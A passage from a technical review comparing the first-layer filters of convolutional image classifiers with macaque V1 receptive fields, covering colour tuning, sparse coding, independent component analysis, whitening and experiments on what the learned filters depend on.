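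Bertoni and colleagues then fitted Gabor functions to the oriented filters of two networks, one with the extra layer and one without. For the network with the extra layer, they first combined each oriented filter with the centre-surround filter into a single pattern over pixels. The mean correlation between filter and fit was 72 per cent in the plain network and 94 per cent in the network with the extra layer. The plain network's filters also tended to be too wide across the stripes. The filters in the network with the extra layer were longer along the stripes, and the line through their values of n_x and n_y had a slope similar to the one for Ringach's cells.

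This is encouraging, but the two fits are not quite comparable. Combining a ragged filter with a smooth one removes some of its irregularities, so part of the rise from 72 to 94 per cent may come from the combining step. That step also ignores the rectification between the two layers. The networks were small and were trained only on greyscale images, and the comparison with the macaque is based on the slopes of fitted lines.

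In the 2021 network of Bertoni and colleagues, which includes a similar extra layer, the next layer had no blob-like filters. When they removed the extra layer, blobs and oriented filters appeared side by side. Bertoni and colleagues present the separation as a similarity to the brain, with one layer corresponding to the geniculate body and the next to the cortex. But blob-like cells are common in macaque V1, so the network without the extra layer resembles it more closely in this respect.

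*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2023) compares three ways of training a first layer of 64 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels. One network had standard training on object labels. Another had adversarial training, which also uses labels but makes small changes to the images that are calculated to mislead the network. The third used no labels, and its first layer learned separately from the layers above. That layer was trained to respond similarly to two slightly different crops of the same small image patch, while keeping different features uncorrelated across patches.

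None of the three methods fully captured the receptive fields of V1. The filters from ordinary training on labels tended towards high frequencies and narrow bandwidths, so each responded to a small range of stripe widths. The other two methods gave filters with a more realistic number of cycles. The layerwise filters came closest to Ringach's distribution of n_x and n_y, including the blobs near the origin, though with some outliers. They also came closest to his two phase clusters but did not match them exactly.

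Parthasarathy and colleagues drew these conclusions mainly from plots, after removing the filters that fitted badly. They also used greyscale versions of the filters. A filter whose red weights are the negatives of its green ones would largely vanish in greyscale, so the comparison is about responses to brightness.

The size of the filters probably contributed to the high frequencies. When Parthasarathy and colleagues compared networks with recorded neurons, the best scale for most networks was 224 pixels across 8 degrees of the monkey's view, or 28 pixels per degree. At that scale, a preference for 4 cycles per degree, which Ringach describes as typical just outside the centre of gaze, is one cycle every seven pixels. If an 11-pixel filter has to hold two envelope widths on either side of its centre, σ_x can be at most 2.75 pixels, and n_x at most 0.39 at this frequency. To reach n_x = 1,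 the stripes would have to repeat every 2.75 pixels, or about 10 cycles per degree. A filter of this size can therefore be narrowly tuned only at high frequencies. Filter size doesn't explain why training on labels should favour narrow tuning, since the other two methods used the same window and produced little of it.

Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that the small window also explains why hand-built models of V1 still predict recorded responses better than any of these learned layers do.

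Besides comparing filter shapes, researchers can show a network the same gratings as a monkey and measure how sharply each unit is tuned, without visualizing its weights. Marques, Schrimpf and DiCarlo (2021), in *Multi-scale hierarchical neural network models that bridge from single neurons*, similarly compared the response properties of single units and macaque V1 cells. In some networks, one processing stage, not necessarily the first layer, closely matched the whole distribution of these properties in the macaque.

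### Colour tuning

Greyscale comparisons leave out about half of AlexNet's first layer. In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018) measured which colours the layer's filters prefer in 35 copies of AlexNet, one already trained and the rest trained from scratch with different random seeds. *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022) describes the procedure in more detail.

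In the training photographs, red, green and blue pixel values are strongly correlated, because a bright pixel tends to be high in all three. Principal component analysis finds three new axes along which the values are uncorrelated. Each filter's preference has a direction in this space, with an elevation of 0° if the filter responds only to colour and 90° if it responds only to brightness.

The filters formed two groups of roughly equal size, one mostly sensitive to colour and the other mostly to brightness. Within the colour group, preferences clustered around two perpendicular axes. Colour cells in the thalamus also favour two axes.

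The likeness is loose. The network's axes come from the statistics of red, green and blue pixels, whereas the brain starts from the signals of three types of cone in the retina. The two share an efficient way of removing correlations, but their colours need not match. The peaks were also broad and became visible only when Flachot pooled the filters of all 35 copies. In any single copy, the preferences covered a wide range of hues.

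The striped patterns in AlexNet's first-layer filters resemble those preferred by simple cells in V1, but the filters' two colour axes resemble those of cells in the thalamus, one stage earlier. Colour cells in V1 prefer a wider variety of hues.

Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported that AlexNet's two halves divided colour and brightness between them in every run. Flachot and Gegenfurtner also checked this, and found the division stronger than chance in 32 of the 35 copies and nearly complete in many. Copies with a stronger division tended to be slightly more accurate (correlation 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than half a per cent across all the copies, so the division made little practical difference.

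The primate visual system also separates colour from brightness early on. AlexNet's divided wiring can't fully explain its two kinds of filter, because Flachot reports the same two kinds in the first layers of VGG-16 and VGG-19, which aren't split into halves. The wiring only sorts the two kinds into separate halves of AlexNet.

Deeper in AlexNet, how strongly units responded to colour depended on the test images. The 2018 study tested the units with coloured discs on a grey background, as physiologists do with monkeys, and found that units in higher layers responded less to colour on average than units in early layers. But the higher units respond to complicated shapes, so a disc of any colour hardly excites them. Units in the last convolutional layer were more responsive to colour when measured relative to their response to grey discs.

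Estimates of how many units are sensitive to colour vary for similar reasons. Engilberge and colleagues found fewer than 15 per cent in every layer of the networks they tested, while Rafegas and colleagues found an average of 32 per cent in another network. Flachot attributes the difference to the test images. Engilberge's group used categories such as planes and sheep, which have no characteristic colour, and filled each image with a single hue, so detectors of coloured edges had nothing to respond to.

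Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, avoided the problem by giving every unit its own stimulus. For each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, they searched the 1.2 million training images for the patch that excited it most. They divided the patch into segments by colour, then varied the hue and chroma (how far the colour is from grey) of one segment at a time without changing the pattern of light and dark. With these stimuli, the last convolutional layer was highly sensitive to colour in all three networks, like the visual areas furthest forward in the primate occipital lobe.

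The units also changed from single to double opponency with depth. A single-opponent unit prefers the same hue across its whole receptive field. A double-opponent unit has opposite preferences in neighbouring parts, such as red over green on the left and green over red on the right, so it responds to a boundary between the two colours but hardly at all to a uniform field of either. Flachot found many double-opponent units in AlexNet's first layer and in the fourth layer of the VGG networks. He thinks this depends on size, because units in both layers cover about 10 pixels, while the 3 by 3 filters at the start of a VGG network have little room for two regions. In experiments, narrowing an early layer also changes how many double-opponent units develop.

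The macaque has both kinds of cell, but a double-opponent unit is hard to match with its biological counterpart in detail. In *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1*, De and Horwitz (2021) note that it was still unclear which visual features these cells represent. There are no equivalent plots of n_x and n_y for these cells, since Ringach mapped responses to brightness.

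The hues that the networks' units prefer are widely spread in early layers and gradually narrow to a single axis, from blue to orange. In the macaque, preferences broaden instead, from narrowest in the thalamus to broader in V1 and no favoured axis in V2. All three networks showed this reversed order, so it isn't specific to AlexNet. This counts against any claim that the layers process colour in the same sequence as the ventral stream.

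One result resembles a finding about human vision. A segment in the wrong hue often excited a unit less than the same segment in grey, and the networks' accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90° from the original, lower even than for grey images. People also take longer to recognise a scene in false colours than one in black and white. However, the human result measures speed and the network result measures errors, and the effect of wrong colours is little evidence of whether the early filters match V1.

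### What a rectified filter leaves out

A first layer could match every distribution described so far and still be an incomplete model of V1, because V1 cells do several things that a rectified filter can't.

If the contrast of an edge doubles, a filter's response doubles too. A cell's response levels off, because the cortex adjusts its sensitivity to the contrast present, an effect known as contrast gain control. A simple model is

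r = c / (c + s)

where c is the contrast and s a constant. With s at 20 per cent, contrasts of 20, 40 and 80 per cent give responses of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8. In fuller versions of the model, the activity of neighbouring cells takes the place of c in the denominator. Parthasarathy and colleagues include local gain control of this sort, along with linear filters and rectification, among the ingredients of the classic hand-built models of early vision.

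AlexNet's normalisation across neighbouring maps is roughly equivalent to gain control. Many later networks instead use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each unit's response and divides by its spread. In describing LGN-CNN, Bertoni and colleagues liken this to normalisation in the retina. They acknowledge that batch normalisation calculates the spread over a whole batch of images, while the retina uses a small neighbourhood of one image, but they expect the difference to matter little. That may be true for the shapes the filters acquire. However, a network normally keeps the average and spread fixed after training, so it scales faint and strong images by the same factor and does not perform gain control.

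Surround suppression is a related effect that extends across space. A grating that fills a V1 cell's receptive field may excite the cell strongly, but a larger grating may excite it less, even though the outer part alone would have no effect. Pixels outside a filter's window have no weight, so they can't suppress its response. AlexNet's normalisation doesn't produce this effect either, because it uses other maps at the same position.

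Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues added sideways connections to the first layer of their 2021 network so that units could influence their neighbours. They trained the filters first, froze them, and then trained the connections, which reach six positions in every direction. Each unit's new response is the average of its original response and the input it receives through these connections. After training, the connections tended to link filters whose preferred orientations would join into a smooth curve. Edges in photographs tend to line up this way, and people tend to group edges that do. Networks with these connections were somewhat more accurate. The connections could in principle produce surround suppression, but the researchers did not test for it.

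These connections run within one layer. V1 also receives feedback from later areas of the cortex, so its response to an edge can depend on how those areas interpret the scene. In AlexNet and the VGG networks, signals travel only forwards, and the 2021 network also has no connections from later layers back to earlier ones.

A filter applied to a photograph does not change over time, whereas a cell's receptive field develops over tens of milliseconds. One of Ringach's cells had its strongest spatial pattern 74 milliseconds after a grating appeared. Another peaked at 56 milliseconds, and its preference then reversed from light to dark. In some cells, usually ones that prefer a particular direction of motion, the stripes drift steadily under the envelope. Ringach excluded these cells because they have no single phase, and he took each of the remaining receptive fields when its pattern was strongest.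 His benchmark therefore contains only static patterns, which makes it easier to match for the networks compared with it here, none of which includes motion.

Complex cells are also missing, because rectification alone can't make a response independent of phase. VOneNet, which Parthasarathy and colleagues used for comparison, includes them by design. Its fixed first stage has 128 simple and 128 complex channels, built from Gabor functions whose parameters follow distributions recorded in macaques. This makes it useful for studying how a V1-like stage affects later layers, but its match with those distributions isn't evidence that training produces V1-like units.

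Many V1 cells also combine signals from both eyes, and small differences between the two images help the brain judge depth. All the networks described here receive a single image. Ringach covered one of the monkey's eyes during his recordings, so comparing a network with his measurements does not test binocular vision.

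## Why natural images lead to oriented filters

Oriented receptive fields developed in both Hubel and Wiesel's cats and AlexNet, although only AlexNet was taught the names of objects, a thousand of them. Both had been exposed to similar images of the world. Theorists have tried to derive filters like those of V1 from the statistics of such images alone, without labels.

### Correlations, edges and sparse responses

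Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, because they tend to lie on the same surface. Splitting the image into gratings, a procedure called Fourier analysis, shows the same regularity in another form, with coarse gratings stronger than fine ones. The amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency, so a grating with twice as many cycles has about half the amplitude and a quarter of the power.

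The correlations between pairs of pixels determine the power at each frequency, but they contain no information about phase, the position of each grating's stripes. Phase matters because a sharp edge occurs where gratings of many frequencies all change from dark to light at the same place. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, showed the limits of pair statistics with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured how often each combination of values occurred in pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart. A new image synthesised with the same pair statistics had no lines, but one synthesised from the statistics of 3 by 3 blocks had short oriented strokes like those of the original.

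Edges also cover only a small part of most images. An edge filter therefore gives a value near zero almost everywhere and a large value now and then, a pattern known as a sparse response. A common measure of it is kurtosis:

K = ⟨(u − ū)⁴⟩ / ⟨(u − ū)²⟩² − 3

where u is the filter's output, ū its mean, and the angle brackets denote an average over patches. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If a filter gives 0 on nine patches out of ten and either 10 or −10 on the tenth, the average square is 10 and the average fourth power is 1,000, so K = 1,000/100 − 3 = 7. Scrambling the phases of a photograph leaves its power spectrum intact but makes the filter responses less sparse, as *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes* illustrates with a natural scene.

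### Redundancy reduction and whitening

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow suggested that the visual system recodes its input to reduce redundancy, so that each feature detector's activity is as independent as possible of the others'. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) write in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* that most attempts to work out this idea, including Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich's theory of early vision, dealt only with pairwise correlations. Whitening removes all such correlations and gives every output the same variance.

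There are many ways to whiten an image. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, and rescaling gives each a variance of 1. Adding and subtracting the two rescaled outputs, then dividing by √2, gives a second pair that is just as white:

```
sum and difference       centre and neighbour

0.53 x₁ + 0.53 x₂         1.49 x₁ − 0.75 x₂
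1.58 x₁ − 1.58 x₂        −0.75 x₁ + 1.49 x₂
```

In general, if C is the table of covariances between pixels, a set of filters W whitens the image when

WᵀW = C⁻¹

If W satisfies this condition, so does RW for any rotation R, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. The filters' squared responses to a pattern v therefore add up to vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀC⁻¹v for every solution. This total is large for fine gratings, which are weak in natural images, and small for coarse ones. Whitening thus fixes the filters' combined sensitivity to each frequency but does not otherwise constrain their individual shapes.

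Principal component analysis gives one solution. Its filters are like the sum and difference above, and on photographs they are gratings that extend across the whole patch. The first few look oriented, but edges don't cause this. In Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), images with the same amplitudes as photographs but random phases produced components that looked identical.

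The symmetric solution, like the centre and neighbour above, gives every pixel a filter with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. Bell and Sejnowski compare these filters to cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus. On real photographs, however, the centre is only one pixel wide. Atick and Redlich avoided this by adding noise to their model. Whitening amplifies fine detail, where noise is strongest relative to the signal, so accounting for noise leads to broader centres. Bell and Sejnowski were sceptical because sharp edges also contain a lot of weak fine detail that an animal presumably wants to keep.

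Some whitening may occur before the retina responds. Small movements of the head and eyes flatten the averaged spectrum up to about 10 cycles per degree, according to *A Riemannian Geometry Theory of Three-Dimensional Binocular Visual Perception*. Chowers and Weiss found that the first layer of convolutional networks also approximately whitens its input, even in networks trained on random labels. But neither finding explains why the filters are oriented, since filters with no preferred orientation whiten an image equally well.

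### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field looked for a code that uses as few active elements as possible for each image. They described a patch as a weighted sum of patterns called basis functions:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Every patch uses the same basis functions φᵢ, but the coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch. A basis function differs slightly from a filter, because basis functions add up to form an image, whereas a filter multiplies an image to produce a response.

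The algorithm looks for the basis functions and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over pixels. The second is a penalty for activity, in which σ sets the scale of the coefficients and λ sets the importance of sparseness relative to accuracy. One of the penalties Olshausen and Field used was S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, the penalty is log 5 = 1.61 for the coefficients (2, 0) and 2 log 3 = 2.20 for (√2, √2). Both pairs have the same sum of squares, but the penalty is lower when only one coefficient is nonzero.

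Learning alternates between two steps. With the basis functions fixed, the algorithm finds the best coefficients for each patch. A coefficient grows if its basis function matches the patch, and shrinks if other active functions already account for the same structure. The penalty also pulls it towards zero. In the second step, the coefficients stay fixed and the basis functions change:

Δφᵢ ∝ ⟨(I − Î) aᵢ⟩

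where Î is the reconstructed patch. Each function moves towards whatever was missing from the reconstruction when that function was active. The algorithm also keeps adjusting the strength of each function so that all the coefficients have the same variance. Without this, it could reduce the penalty simply by making the functions stronger and the coefficients smaller.

Olshausen and Field whitened ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and filtered out the finest detail. They then trained 192 basis functions, starting from random values, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority were localised, oriented and band-pass, each responding to a limited range of spatial frequencies. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, compared with 7 for random basis functions under the same penalty. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent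 of the image variance.

The penalty has no stripes or edges built into it, and tests on artificial images confirm that the algorithm doesn't always produce them. It learned single-pixel basis functions from images made of a few active pixels, and full gratings from images made of a few gratings. It learned localised, oriented functions only from images that contained localised, oriented structure.

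The basis functions matched simple cells approximately. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in the cortex, and their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2. Because a basis function is not strictly a receptive field, Olshausen and Field also mapped how each coefficient responded to small spots, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done with cells. The resulting fields were very similar to the basis functions.

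### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski started from Barlow's idea of independence instead of sparseness. They had previously worked on separating the voices in a mixed recording, and they likewise treated an image patch as a mixture x = As of unknown sources s. They had to find filters W whose outputs u = Wx recover the sources, without knowing the mixing matrix A.

Independence is a stronger requirement than whitening. The joint probability of the outputs has to equal the product of their separate probabilities:

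p(u₁, u₂, …) = p(u₁) p(u₂) …

Filter outputs can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, two filters might respond strongly to the same patches, with signs that agree as often as they disagree. Their correlation would be zero, but a strong response in one would still predict a strong response in the other.

The algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1, and then adjusts the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the results, a measure of how widely and evenly they vary. For two outputs, this entropy equals

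H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂)

where I is the information they share. Raising the total therefore tends to reduce shared information. If the curve matches the cumulative distribution of the sources, the maximum coincides with independence. Bell and Sejnowski didn't know that distribution, but their curve suits sources that are usually near zero and occasionally large, so the method contains an assumption of sparseness too.

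The 144 filters were trained on 17,595 patches, each 12 by 12 pixels, from four scenes of trees, leaves and similar subjects. The table compares them with the two whitening solutions. All three sets have uncorrelated outputs, so the higher kurtosis in the last row comes from structure that pairwise correlations don't capture.

| Method | Typical filter | Mean kurtosis of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Grating across the whole patch | 3.74 |
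| Symmetric whitening | One-pixel centre with a surround | 4.5 |
| Independent component analysis | Localised and usually oriented | 10.04 |

Most of the independent component filters preferred high spatial frequencies, whereas the preferences of cells in the cortex span several octaves. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed photographs, they obtained basis functions at several scales, much like his. Some of the difference between their results and Olshausen's therefore came from how the researchers had prepared the images.

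Sparse coding and independent component analysis used no object labels, and each needed only a handful of photographs. AlexNet learned differently, because Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it to reduce classification errors, not to reconstruct images or make its first-layer outputs independent. The two earlier methods show that oriented filters describe natural images well, but explaining why a classifier would learn such filters requires a further argument.

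### An argument from convolution

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, look for that argument in the network's architecture instead of its training images. They begin with a mathematical property of convolution: a sine wave that passes through any convolutional filter comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency. The filter can change only its strength and phase. Here the filter 1 1 1, which adds each value to its two neighbours, acts on a wave that repeats every six positions:

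```
before    1   0.5  -0.5   -1   -0.5   0.5   1   0.5
after     2    1    -1    -2    -1     1    2    1
```

The wave doubles but keeps its shape, which makes it an eigenfunction of the operation. To handle changes of phase as well, mathematicians combine a cosine and a sine into a complex exponential, e^(iux) = cos ux + i sin ux.

These waves extend forever, while a network's filters cover only a few pixels. Hadji and Wildes make the waves local by multiplying them by a window that fades with distance from its centre. In two dimensions, a Gaussian window gives a Gabor function. They argue that training pushes a network to represent as much of its input as possible, and that these localised waves are the natural way to do this. If they are right, oriented filters should appear in every convolutional layer, whatever the training images or the learning algorithm.

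The eigenfunction property holds, but it describes the signals that pass through a filter, not the filter's weights. Sine waves are eigenfunctions of the filter 1 1 1, which has no stripes, and of a filter with random weights. The conclusion therefore rests on the additional assumption about what training does. Even if training did lead a network to represent all of its input, Gabor functions wouldn't be the only option, because a set of single-pixel filters also captures everything in an image. In addition, sparse coding and independent component analysis produced oriented filters from separate patches, without convolution.

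Hadji and Wildes fitted Gabor-like functions to the filters in all layers of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Most of the errors (root-mean-square differences between weights and fit) were below 0.1. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in every other layer. For comparison, adding about 6 per cent noise to a perfect Gabor-like function produced an error of 0.04.

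These small errors are hard to interpret. The deeper filters in these networks are mostly 3 by 3, too small for a good fit to mean much. The error also depends on the size of the weights. Filter size can't explain why VGG-16's errors dropped sharply after the first layer, because its filters are 3 by 3 throughout, but smaller weights in the deeper layers could. Hadji and Wildes don't mention rescaling the filters to a common size or report fits to untrained networks. Either would have helped to show what the small errors mean.

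In 1986, a network built by Ralph Linsker learned oriented filters from random noise, which shows that photographs aren't always necessary. However, the network had several layers, and overlapping connections in the early layers made neighbouring responses similar even though the pixels were independent. The later layers therefore received correlated input, as they would from a photograph.

### Fourier features from invariance

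Invariance can also lead to striped weights. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Harmonics of Learning* that if a network of a certain kind gives the same output when any transformation from a finite group is applied to its input, its weights must be harmonics of that group. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as rotations by multiples of 60°. Harmonics are the group's equivalent of sine waves.

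The simplest case is a row of d pixels that shifts sideways, with pixels that leave one end returning at the other. Take a unit with complex weights w whose output is |w · x|². Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the opposite way. If the output never changes, whatever the input, then shifting the weights by one pixel can only multiply all of them by some complex number c of size 1. After d shifts the weights are back where they started, so c^d = 1. With four pixels, c can be 1, i, −1 or −i. Choosing i gives weights such as

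```
complex weights    1   i  -1  -i
real part          1   0  -1   0
imaginary part     0   1   0  -1
```

The real and imaginary parts are two gratings of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, although the requirement that led to them doesn't involve stripes. Adding their squared responses gives |w · x|², the same calculation as in the standard model of a complex cell.

The theorem extends to transformations whose order matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, though the harmonics are then matrices instead of single numbers. Marchetti and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of signals related by a hidden transformation. They could work out the group's whole multiplication table (the result of combining any two transformations) from the learned weights, and usually still could when the data was moderately noisy.

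The gratings from this theorem fill the entire input, unlike the filters in AlexNet or the receptive fields in V1. Marchetti and colleagues say their theory would need to be extended to cover Gabor functions. The theorem also assumes complex weights and exact invariance to shifts, while ordinary networks have real weights and those that recognise objects are only roughly invariant. It gives a reason to expect filters that are selective for frequency, but not yet small oriented patches.

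### Many objectives, similar filters

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explain why such different theories lead to similar filters. In Hebbian learning, a connection changes according to the joint activity of its input and output. Their general rule is

Δw ∝ x f(w · x)

where x is the input, w the weights and f a curve that depends on the model. They show that sparse coding with a single unit reduces to this rule, as do common forms of independent component analysis and several models of how synapses change.

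On average, the rule increases ⟨F(w · x)⟩, where F is the integral of f. For example, if f(u) = u³, then F(u) = u⁴/4. When the input is white and the weight vector has a fixed length, the variance of the output can't change, so increasing the output's mean fourth power increases its kurtosis. The rule therefore finds the sparsest outputs available, which in photographs come from localised edges.

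Brito and Gerstner tried ten curves on whitened photographs. Seven produced localised, oriented filters, and reversing the sign of any of those seven produced random-looking patterns instead. Of the other three, two symmetric curves produced localised filters without a preferred orientation, and a straight line produced no selective filters because whitening gives every direction the same variance.

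Other methods produce similar filters. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes a probabilistic model whose filters resemble those of independent component analysis. In *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, a simulated neuron developed an oriented filter through changes in its synapses and excitability. Marchetti and colleagues name two more methods, training to predict the next frame of a video and training to keep responses stable over time.

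Because many theories predict oriented filters, finding them in V1 is poor evidence that the brain maximises sparseness, independence or anything else in particular. Similarly, if a brain and a classifier both have oriented filters, they may have adapted to similar images while learning to do different things with them. The filters do count against a few possibilities, such as a system that learns only from pairwise correlations and has no other constraint on the shape of its filters.

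More detailed measurements might distinguish between the theories, but Brito and Gerstner advise caution here too. In their simulations, the number of units and the way the images were prepared could change the filters' shapes more than the learning curve did. Ringach's finding that filters from efficient-coding theories have too many stripes may therefore reflect such choices as much as the theories. The comparison by Parthasarathy and colleagues is more informative about training, because their three methods produced different distributions of shapes even though the filters were the same size.

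Brito and Gerstner's rule may also explain why a classifier learns these filters. Backpropagation changes a first-layer filter in proportion to its input patch multiplied by an error signal, which has the same general form as their rule. However, the error signal depends on the labels and every later layer, not just on the filter's own output, so their results don't necessarily apply to classifiers. A direct test would be to train the same convolutional network on photographs and on versions with scrambled phases. The oriented filters should weaken or disappear in the second network if they come from edges, but survive if Hadji and Wildes's argument is correct.

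## Training experiments on what the filters depend on

The first-layer filters of a classifier could depend on the training images, the labels, the network's wiring or the learning rule. Researchers have tested this by changing one or another of these factors and training the network again.

### The energy profile

It is hard to compare two trained layers filter by filter, because the filters come out in a different order each time and one layer may have more of them than the other. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, compared whole layers instead. They cut the training images into patches the size of one filter and found the principal components of these patches, which for photographs are roughly gratings, from coarse to fine. A layer's energy profile is its sensitivity to each component:

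eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

where uᵢ is the i-th component, wₖ is the k-th filter, and the sum runs over all K filters. A layer of 3 by 3 colour filters has a profile of 27 numbers, because patches of that size have 27 components. The correlation between two profiles measures how similar the layers are.

The profile shows which frequencies a layer responds to, but not the shapes of its filters. For example, the sum-and-difference filters and the centre-and-neighbour filters both whiten a pair of pixels and have identical profiles. Similarly, a layer of oriented filters can have the same profile as a layer of centre-surround filters.

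Chowers and Weiss trained the network VGG11 on three collections of images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 categories, respectively, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The table gives the average correlations between profiles.

| Layers compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
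| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

With its random starting weights, the layer is about equally sensitive to all frequencies. After training, it is most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and much less sensitive to very coarse and very fine ones. Agreement is weaker between VGG11 and ResNet18 than between copies of VGG11, so architecture has some effect.

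### Random labels and frozen filters

Intermediate frequencies might be the most useful for recognising objects, because fine detail is often noisy and the coarsest patterns change with the lighting. Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they assigned the labels at random. A network can still learn such labels by memorising the training images, but no frequency should be especially useful for recognising categories that don't exist. The profiles nevertheless correlated at 0.90 or more with those from true labels. This is a little below the agreement between networks with different starting weights, so true labels may have a small effect.

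Second, they took VGG networks of several depths, froze the first layer at its random starting weights, and trained the rest of the network on CIFAR-10. Freezing made less difference in deeper networks, and in the deepest ones accuracy was almost the same as with a trained first layer. The later layers had apparently learned to use the random filters' output.

These results are evidence against the idea that the filters form because they are useful. Training changes the first layer in the same way nearly every time, even when the labels are meaningless, and a deep network does not need the change.

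### Whitening as a by-product of gradient descent

Chowers and Weiss looked for the cause in a much simpler network, with one layer of filters and no rectification. Its output is the average of all the filters' responses across the image, and it learns by gradient descent on the squared error. Let a be the network's sensitivity to one component, λ² the variance of that component in the training patches, and b the covariance between the component and the labels. Each training step then changes a by

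Δa = η(b − λ²a)

where η is the learning rate. Starting from zero, the sensitivity after t steps is

a = b · (1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ²

If the labels have nothing to do with the component, b should be zero. In a finite training set, however, there will be some accidental covariance, and its typical size is proportional to λ, since a component that varies more also covaries more by accident. Replacing b with λ and ignoring the sign gives the energy profile, up to a constant:

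e ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t| / λ

Here are the values for a strong, a medium and a weak component, with η = 0.1. In photographs, these correspond to coarse, intermediate and fine gratings.

| Variance λ² | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 |

The network learns strong components first. With unlimited training, its sensitivity becomes proportional to 1/λ, which whitens the image by making every component equally strong in the output. After 1,000 steps, it has whitened the strong component and most of the medium one but has hardly started on the weak one, so it is most sensitive to the medium one. The sensitivity of real networks also peaks at components of medium strength.

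Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with real networks using the number of steps that fitted best. The correlations were between 0.90 and 0.96, compared with about 0.1 for random starting weights. Fitting the number of steps makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so their other checks are valuable. When they amplified one component in every training patch, the trained network's profile changed as the formula predicted. They also measured the correlation between a layer's outputs at two places 10 pixels apart. It was above 0.5 for the original pixels and almost the same after random filters, but only about 0.2 after trained ones, compared with the zero that full whitening would have produced.

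The formula assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, which is not true of photographs. It still works for real networks, which suggests that this assumption matters little for the profile. A more serious limit is that every filter in the simple network receives the same update at each step, so training adds the same pattern to all of them. The theory therefore can't explain how AlexNet's filters came to have many different angles and colours.

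The formula also cannot explain why the filters are oriented, because it depends on the images only through the variances of their components, which contain almost no information about edges.

### Moving filters to a new task

If the first layer depends so little on the labels, a first layer trained for one task should work for another. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this with a close copy of AlexNet in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They remark that Gabor-like filters and colour blobs are so common in first layers that researchers who don't find them suspect a software bug.

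Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet's thousand categories at random into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained a network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network does as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers are general, at least for these two tasks.

A network with copied layers may also do badly because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and new upper layers may fail to relearn that arrangement. To measure this effect, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network into another network trained on B. Any loss of accuracy there can't come from a change of task.

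The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers lowered accuracy slightly, and copying four or more lowered it further. The control showed that most of the loss at layers three to five came from separating layers that had adapted to each other. At layers six and seven, most of the loss came from features specific to the old task.

Accuracy fell more when the tasks were less alike. When all seven layers were copied, it fell by 8 percentage points if the two tasks used random sets of categories, and by 25 points if one task used man-made things and the other natural things. If the copied layers could continue learning on the new task, the network was on average 1.6 points more accurate than one trained from scratch, even though the new task had about 645,000 images of its own.

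Both tasks used photographs from the same collection, so the experiment shows that the early layers generalize across object categories, but not that they would suit X-rays or written text.

Yosinski and colleagues also tried random filters in the early layers, and their results seem to conflict with those of Chowers and Weiss. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three. Because the network with three random layers failed to train at all, they warn that other settings might have made random weights work much better.

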